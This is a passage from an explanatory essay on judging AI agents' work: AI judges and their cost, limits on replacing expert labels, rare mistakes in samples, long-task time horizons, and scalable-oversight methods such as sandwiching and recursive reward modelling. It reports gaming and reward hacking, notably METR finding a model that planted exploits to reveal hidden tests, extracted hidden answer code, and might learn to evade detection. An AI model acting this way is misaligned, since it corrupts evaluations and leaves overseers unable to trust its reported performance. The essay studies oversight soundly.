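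1. A language model reads the recorded positions and actions as text, and a second model, which can process images, looks at key frames from the video.
2. Each model answers several times, with the order of the clips changed, and the majority answer counts. Its confidence combines how sure it claimed to be with how often its answers agreed.
3. If the two models agree and at least one is confident, their answer stands. If they disagree, the program favours the image model when the clips look very different and the text model when the movements differ more in their timing. If neither is confident, the program records no preference.

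The language model also writes short programs that produce plausible early attempts at the task, so the judges have something better than random movement to compare. Later it makes small changes to preferred clips, such as delaying the gripper's closing, to help the reward model learn which step mattered.

On eight tasks, the resulting agents generally came close to agents trained on synthetic labels, and on two tasks they did better. But the agents with AI judges also had the extra attempts and edited clips, and performed worse without them, so these results don't show that the AI's answers were better than those of a program that knows the true reward. They also don't show how the AI judges compare with people, because the comparison was with a program. AI judges may have one advantage over people, since a model that reads the recorded positions could notice that a gripper is not touching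 the ball even if the camera can't show it.

AI judges are not always cheaper than people. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or four cents each, while the 2017 contractors cost about 0.7 cents per answer. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was judging written responses, but it shows that the large saving comes from replacing experts. Wang and colleagues found that using a smaller model reduced their costs by 94%, but also reduced performance by 16% to 26%.

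Asking the same model several times mostly removes its random errors, as asking many people does. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors that can remain, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and what the model knows. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared about 150 ways of checking robots and found that the easier a verdict is to obtain, the less can be inferred about the task from a high score.

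### How many expert verdicts an AI judge can save

If experts check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts, a developer can estimate its bias and subtract it. Suppose that an AI judge approves 86% of an agent's 10,000 outputs. An expert checks another 200 and approves 70% of them, while the AI judge approves 84% of the same 200. The AI judge is too generous by 14 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 72%. With $\tilde s$ for the AI's verdicts (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and $s$ for the expert's, the calculation is

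$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs that only the AI judged and $n$ the number that both did.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much expert labour such corrections can save. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the best possible correction makes each expert verdict worth at most

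$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

verdicts without the AI, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the AI's. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the AI judge agrees with the expert no more often than the agent succeeds at its task. In that case the AI saves at most half of the expert labels.

The saving is often smaller. If an agent is right 80% of the time and an AI judge judges both good and bad outputs correctly 80% of the time, $\rho^2$ is about 0.26, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 expert verdicts still needs about 735. If the judge is right 95% of the time, $\rho^2$ is about 0.73 and the developer needs about 268.

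The proof assumes that verdicts are either right or wrong, that the expert checks outputs chosen at random, that the correction is right on average, and that the AI judge agrees with the expert at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graded verdicts with this kind of correction. The comparison between judge and agent also assumes that judging the task is about as hard as doing it. If judging is much easier, as with a backflip, an AI judge can be more reliable than the agent it judges, and the limit of one half no longer applies.

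In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, model judges could replace less than half of the trusted labels needed, except when strong models judged much weaker ones. With graded verdicts, they could also replace slightly more than half when evaluating a model only five percentage points less accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

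Without correction, a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two agents also get those 80 right, but one answers five of the other 20 correctly and the better one answers 15. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong and the agents' remaining wrong answers right, so it gives the first agent 95 points instead of 85 and the better one 85 instead of 95.

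This result is about measuring an agent, so it doesn't set a minimum number of labels for training one. It does apply when an expert checks whether the agent is learning to exploit the judge. If such a check needs 400 expert verdicts, an AI judge no better than the agent can reduce that to 200 at best. At ten minutes each, 200 verdicts take 33 hours, and later versions have to be checked again. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate AI answers to executives' decisions, notes that an organisation gradually loses access to the experts who took part.

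Using a model trained on expert scores to supply the missing ones can weaken an evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test suite in which people scored 15 of 54 items and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this "a real weakness" because, for most of the suite, agreement with the labels is agreement with another model.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

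An AI judge could decide the easy cases and send the rest to an expert. If it sent 5% of 5,500 pairs, the expert would have 275 to judge, which would take about 46 hours at ten minutes each.

Robots that ask for help work on a similar principle. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which hands control to a person when the robot is in an unfamiliar state or seems likely to fail, within a set limit on how often it may ask. Sirius-Fleet, a system for groups of robots, tries to predict failures and asks less often as the robots improve. Selective requests are therefore feasible when a person corrects the robot's actions, but neither system tests how well they would work when the person compares clips.

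Sending an expert only the cases the AI judge finds difficult fails when the judge is confident but wrong. A judge that has never learned what solvent does to varnish has no reason to mark the clip as difficult, so the expert never receives it. Leaving the hard cases out altogether is worse. Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge that abstains more often on some agents' work than on others' can bias the evaluation in a new way. A developer would therefore need to send the expert some random cases as well as the hard ones, including cases the AI was certain about.

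### Trading many quick judgements for a few expert ones

These savings support an argument for abandoning quick judgements. Contractors had to judge in four seconds because agents needed thousands of judgements. If an agent needs only a few hundred, an expert can spend ten minutes on each one, watching the whole recording, looking at a second camera and reading the log. Several of the earlier premises would then no longer apply.

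The table shows the time involved. The ten-minute column assumes that the number of labels stays the same.

| Task | Labels | Who answered | At 4 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 | Contractors | 6.1 hours | 917 hours |
| Simulated robot, 2017 | 700 | Mostly contractors | 47 minutes | 117 hours |
| Backflip, 2017 | 900 | Authors | 1 hour | 150 hours |
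| Backflip, PEBBLE | 50 | Authors | 3 minutes | 8 hours |
| Waving a leg, PEBBLE | 200 | Authors | 13 minutes | 33 hours |
| Walking and running, PEBBLE | 1,400 | A program | 1.6 hours | 233 hours |
| Hardest robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE | Up to 50,000 | A program | 56 hours | 8,333 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 117 hours of an expert's work is about three weeks, 917 hours is a little over five months, and 8,333 hours is about four years. A company might well pay for three weeks if the agent's mistakes are expensive, and eight hours would be cheap for almost any serious use.

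The assumption in the last column may be too optimistic. It is harder to tell which step deserved the credit from a ten-minute judgement of a long recording, so the agent may need more judgements than it would with short clips. PEBBLE's figures come from clips of a second or less, so they don't show how many ten-minute judgements would be enough.

The value of an expert's time also depends on which errors it removes. Fifteen quick answers take one minute in total instead of ten, and a majority vote reduces random errors but not mistakes the judges share. Expert time is therefore best used on comparisons where a shared mistake is likely, while quick judges can decide questions such as whether the robot is upright.

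### Learning the wrong thing sooner

Feedback efficiency measures how quickly an agent learns what the judgements imply, including when they are wrong. If the judge likes the shine that solvent gives a varnished table, an efficient agent needs fewer judgements before it uses solvent on every table. Relabelling also applies the mistake to the agent's past actions, because the program raises the reward for every earlier use of solvent.

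Each mistake also matters more when there are fewer labels. With 50 labels, one wrong answer is 2% of all the information the agent gets about its goal. An efficient method reduces the number of judgements needed, but it doesn't check whether they are good. Asking fewer questions also gives the developer fewer chances to notice that the agent has begun to exploit the reward model, unless the developer spreads the questions over the whole of training.

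### What a small sample misses

Some of the most serious mistakes are rare. Suppose that the office robot throws away somebody's phone in one of every 100,000 clips. The chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen clips shows it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^n.$$

If a robot threw away a phone in one of every 100,000 clips, it would do so about 20 times in a training run of 50 million steps, or two million clips of 25 steps. The 5,500 comparisons of an Atari run contain 11,000 clips, which would give the judges about a 10% chance of seeing this at least once. The chance would fall to 1.4% with 700 comparisons and 0.1% with 50. For a 95% chance, the judges would need about 300,000 clips, or 150,000 comparisons.

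A clean sample also can't rule out a rare mistake. If none of 11,000 random clips shows a phone in the bin, we can say with 95% confidence only that this happens in fewer than about one clip in 3,700. With 100 clips, the limit is about one in 34. Even if one clip does show it, the reward model has only one human judgement from which to learn that phones matter.

The chance of seeing a rare mistake depends on how much behaviour the judges watch, rather than how many answers they give. An expert who watched 700 ten-minute recordings at normal speed would see as much behaviour as in about 250,000 short clips, and would have roughly a 92% chance of coming across the phone. An expert who instead spent each ten minutes studying one short clip would have no better chance than a contractor. For finding rare mistakes, experts' time is therefore better spent watching more of what the robot does than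 judging a short clip more carefully.

Choosing clips on which reward models disagree might help, since they may disagree about situations that were rare in their training data. They may also agree, for instance because none of them has learned to tell a phone from rubbish. An AI judge could instead screen all two million clips and pass the suspicious ones to an expert. But if it wrongly flagged just 1% of them, the expert would have to check 20,000 clips to find 20 phones, which would take over 3,300 hours at ten minutes per clip. For the work to fit into a week, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

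## Judging agents whose work takes hours

People could see at a glance what the robots and Atari agents of 2017 were doing. Many present agents write software or carry out research, and one job can replace a day or more of skilled work. If an agent moves a company's payroll to a new program, a clerk can tell a correct payslip from a wrong one, so the first premise holds fairly well, but the other five are all weaker. A clip of a second and a half shows only a few lines of code. The screen doesn't show what is in the database, and the clerk may not know the tax rules that the code applies. An agent trained on the clerk's approval could learn to write tidy code that pays people the wrong amount. Anyone able to check the whole job would need hours each time.

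### How long the jobs are

The length of task an AI model can complete is usually measured by its time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes to finish the task.

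According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on it, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half.

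The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most that METR's set of software tasks can measure. These figures refer to human working time, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the agent runs.

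A model working at its horizon fails half the time, so somebody has to find out which half.

### Why clips do not add up to a verdict

Sixteen hours of footage of a person doing such a job would make 38,400 clips of 1.5 seconds. A judge who saw each clip once, in pairs, and took four seconds per answer would need over 21 hours, longer than the job itself. The judge would therefore have to see a sample.

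Suppose a job fails if any of its 38,400 clips contains a ruinous mistake, and each clip independently has probability $q$ of containing one. The share of jobs that succeed is then $(1-q)^{38{,}400}$.

| Clips with a ruinous mistake | Sixteen-hour jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3,700 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 55,400 | 50% |
| 1 in 364,000 | 90% |

If a judge finds no mistakes in 11,000 sampled clips, the agent could still be making nearly one mistake in every 3,700, enough to ruin practically every job. The judge would also have to watch hundreds of thousands of sampled clips to tell an agent that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds nine times in ten. An expert who checked 20 finished jobs from each agent would expect to find 10 good ones from the first and 18 from the second.

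Real mistakes are more complicated than this. Agents often notice an error and repair it, so a clip with a mistake may come from a job that ended well. Other mistakes can't be seen in any single clip. For example, the payroll agent might store salaries as monthly amounts in its second hour, then write code in its thirteenth that treats them as annual. The 38,400 clips form about 737 million pairs, so a judge who compared 5,500 random pairs would have roughly a 1 in 134,000 chance of seeing the clips of these two steps side by side. The judge would then have to notice that they conflict instead of choosing the better one.

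The natural alternative to watching the work is to judge the result. If the new program produces correct payslips, it hardly matters what the agent did in its second hour. Reward modelling was attractive because it made the same move from judging actions to judging outcomes. This is the right approach for many jobs, but it depends on the result being good evidence of how well the work was done.

### A passing result that proves little

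METR (2026) had trouble with cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

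The model's estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Figures from the same recorded work differ by a factor of about 24, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

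To score these runs, a judge has to know how the agent got its result and which methods the task allowed. A short clip could show the agent opening a file, but a contractor who didn't know the file was off limits would mistake this for ordinary programming.

METR did not test human judges, and the post gives no error rate for its detection of cheating. Any cheating that METR missed counts as a success, so even the lowest figure may be too high. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, which somebody judging finished work usually can't. It warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be ambiguous in the same way as a rise in approval.

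### Research judged by people who knew the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that, unlike a program, has no tests. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions better than almost anyone, then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would review a conference submission.

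The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without human help and had proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. Their failures were in judgement. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

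Almost any clip from those six days would probably have shown competent programming. The decision to rely on a tiny dataset might take only a minute, and it was a bad one because the agent had the time and money to do better. A judge has to know the budget, the research question and what counts as evidence in the field to recognise that.

Someone without the authors' expertise could also have rejected these papers, on length alone. Both broke the conference's formal requirements, including the page limit, and the reviewers found the writing dense and unclear. Kirgis and colleagues did not test quick or non-expert judges, so the study does not show how much worse such judges would have done. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around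 it, reproduced nearly all the same failures.

The study does show how much work a trustworthy verdict takes. The reviewers had worked on their questions for months, and Kirgis and colleagues say that reviews this thorough take days, which is why they could study only two papers. Ordinary peer review takes less work but is much less consistent. The study cites experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer who submits enough AI-written papers to such a process will eventually get one accepted.

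### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Experts can also become quick judges if they have enough work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technical chief had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

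The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer went on writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without a word roughly doubled.

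People did not review less in total. If the shares and the volumes start from the same months, the number of changes that drew a written comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The reviewers presumably knew as much about software as before, but they lacked time for each change.

It is unclear whether the loss of review did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may therefore have been unnecessary, which would favour quick judgement. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The reversal rate is also a poor guide when output is growing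 fast, because new changes dilute it. The data come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

The study did not test whether approvals without comments are less accurate than those with comments. It does suggest that experts can stop reviewing everything without anyone deciding that they should. The company's target counted merged changes, which did not reflect the shift.

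### Testing whether help works

If experts are too slow and non-experts know too little, the obvious remedy is to help the non-experts, perhaps with AI. Testing such help requires a way to check whether the assisted judges were right. Bowman and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts.

1. The researchers choose a task on which the model has useful knowledge that non-experts lack, but still makes mistakes that an expert could identify.
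2. Non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers and use any method under test, but they may not consult an expert.
3. Experts, or answers that experts have established, supply the score at the end.

If the assisted non-experts score nearly as well as the experts, the method has made up for missing expertise. Comparing the non-experts with the model alone is just as important, because people who accept all of the model's answers will score exactly as well as the model.

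Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study talked to a model about factual questions and questions on long texts, and did better than either the model alone or people without it. This was encouraging, given how simple the help was. But sandwiching, the design they used, needs an expert verdict for every item. That is easy to get for a multiple-choice question but, as the two NeurIPS papers show, extremely expensive for a week of research. Where no expert can judge the work, the design can't be used.

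### Assistants for the judge

Leike and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of help called recursive reward modelling. The user first trains agents on tasks simple enough to judge, and these agents then help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. With the payroll job, it might work like this:

1. The user trains three assistants by comparing their outputs. The first runs the old and new programs on the same employees and lists the payslips that differ. The second finds each line of code that applies a tax rule and puts the official wording next to it. The third traces where every number on a payslip came from. A clerk can check samples of all this.
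2. The payroll agent does the whole job twice, in different ways.
3. The assistants examine both versions. The clerk reads their reports and decides which version is better.
4. Many such decisions train the reward model for the payroll agent.
5. Once the payroll agent is reliable, it can help somebody evaluate an agent that runs the company's entire accounts.

The clerk never has to read the program. Each decision is still a fairly quick comparison, but the clerk compares reports that contain the relevant information instead of random moments. This directly addresses the problems of the clip and the view, and part of the problem of missing knowledge.

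The scheme relies on evaluation being easier than production at every level, and on somebody having thought of the right assistants. Suppose that one of the three assistants looks for the kinds of error that make up 80% of the payroll agent's mistakes, that the assistants find 90% of those, and that the clerk understands 90% of what they report. The clerk then learns of about 65% of the mistakes. Training on the clerk's decisions would discourage the mistakes the clerk learns of and leave the other 35% alone, or encourage them if they make the reports look better. The assistants have also learned from human approval, so they may produce reports that are pleasant to read but leave out awkward details. Leike and colleagues present the idea as a research direction that is not guaranteed to succeed.

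### Judges who go along with the model

All these schemes assume that people make good use of the help. Recchia and colleagues questioned this by reanalysing the data from the sandwiching study. On its factual questions, people whose final answer was right had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had exposed the model's errors by cross-examining it, one might expect the opposite. On the questions about long texts, the number of turns made no difference.

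Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. The person would average 47.5% alone, but 75.5% by deferring to the model instead of guessing.

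| Who answers | Calculation | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30% + 70% × 25% | 47.5% |
| Model alone | | 65% |
| Person when sure, otherwise model | 30% + 70% × 65% | 75.5% |

The gain comes entirely from things the person knows and the model does not. Once a better model also knows those things, the same strategy adds nothing. The evidence for this reading is indirect, though, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning the model helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy likely contributed to the earlier result.

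They then ran two experiments on questions that participants probably couldn't answer alone. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, described in Recchia and colleagues' longer preprint, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

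| | Right |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Participants before help | 55% |
| Participants after talking to the model | 71% |
| The same, without the two arguments | 69% |
| The same, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| AI answer and online research | 74% |
| AI answer, list of points to check and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (ten people) | 73% |
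| Model alone | 75% |

In the first experiment, people judged clearly better with help than without it, but still not as well as the model they were supposed to be checking. Reading the two arguments made no statistically significant difference.

Participants did catch some errors. The model's initial answer was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, 192 cases in all, and participants got 72 of those (38%) right, well above what blind deference would produce. But judging by the overall score, they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, so they lost more than they gained. Nor did all 72 come from spotting the model's error. In 20, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, participants had pressed the wrong button, learned nothing useful or had some other reason for being right. In the remaining 40, they had got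 the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them.

Judges who had read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. This is the most promising result in the study, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. Contradictions are also a weakness of older models. A model that gave a consistent account would leave the judge fewer contradictions to find, as the trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiments did.

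The second experiment is more troubling because participants were not rushed. They had 20 minutes per question, or about 16 hours each for 48 short answers. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. An answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who confirms one of them may trust the conclusion too much. A bonus of $15 for every right answer in the later part of the experiment did not prevent this effect.

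The checklist may have failed because it was not very good. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

Only ten people worked without the AI's answers, too few to compare averages precisely, as the margin of error is about nine points either way. But their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw the AI's answers scored close to 75%, the score for accepting every answer. If they got those scores by following the AI, they shared its mistakes, and a majority vote among them would mostly return the AI's answer.

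These results cover simple kinds of help, two-option questions and models from 2023, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they provide little evidence about more elaborate methods. There is some evidence that those can work. Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after hearing from one AI consultant, by 4% to 10%. In many such experiments, however, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is a bad strategy. Recchia and colleagues used the harder test of beating an AI that picks its own answer and is usually right.

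### Combining separate judgements

Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Adding the AI helped at tasks where people were better than it, but adding people usually made the result worse where the AI was better. This is discouraging for long jobs, because people want help where the AI knows more than they do.

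Another possibility is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them afterwards. Take an AI that is right 75% of the time and a person who researches the same two-option questions without seeing its answers and is right 73% of the time, as in the second experiment. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 38.5% of questions. An expert who settled only those would bring the total to

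$$1 - (0.25 \times 0.27) = 93.25\%.$$

The person would have exposed nearly three quarters of the AI's errors despite being no better than the AI. If the same person had seen the AI's answer first and gone along with it, there would be no disagreements for the expert to settle. In practice, the two won't err independently, because some questions are hard for everyone, and the expert would still have to judge more than a third of the cases. But the calculation shows why a second opinion is most useful when the person giving it hasn't heard the first.

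Evidence from scientific reviewing suggests that people and AIs notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a human and an AI and 3.4% for two humans, so a second AI adds less that is new than a human does. A panel of three AIs picked out 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the same specific criticisms, so leaving out the humans would lose about half of their criticisms.

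Two people who review the same long piece of work find few of the same problems, so no single reviewer, however expert, finds most of what is wrong with it. A developer who wants a thorough check of a sixteen-hour job needs several reviewers of different kinds.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were instructed to send their drafts to AI reviewers. They did so over dozens of rounds, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents added caveats and carried on. Their AI reviews never recommended acceptance, so a non-expert who relied on them would have correctly rejected both papers. But the experiment included no good papers, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would simply have rejected everything.
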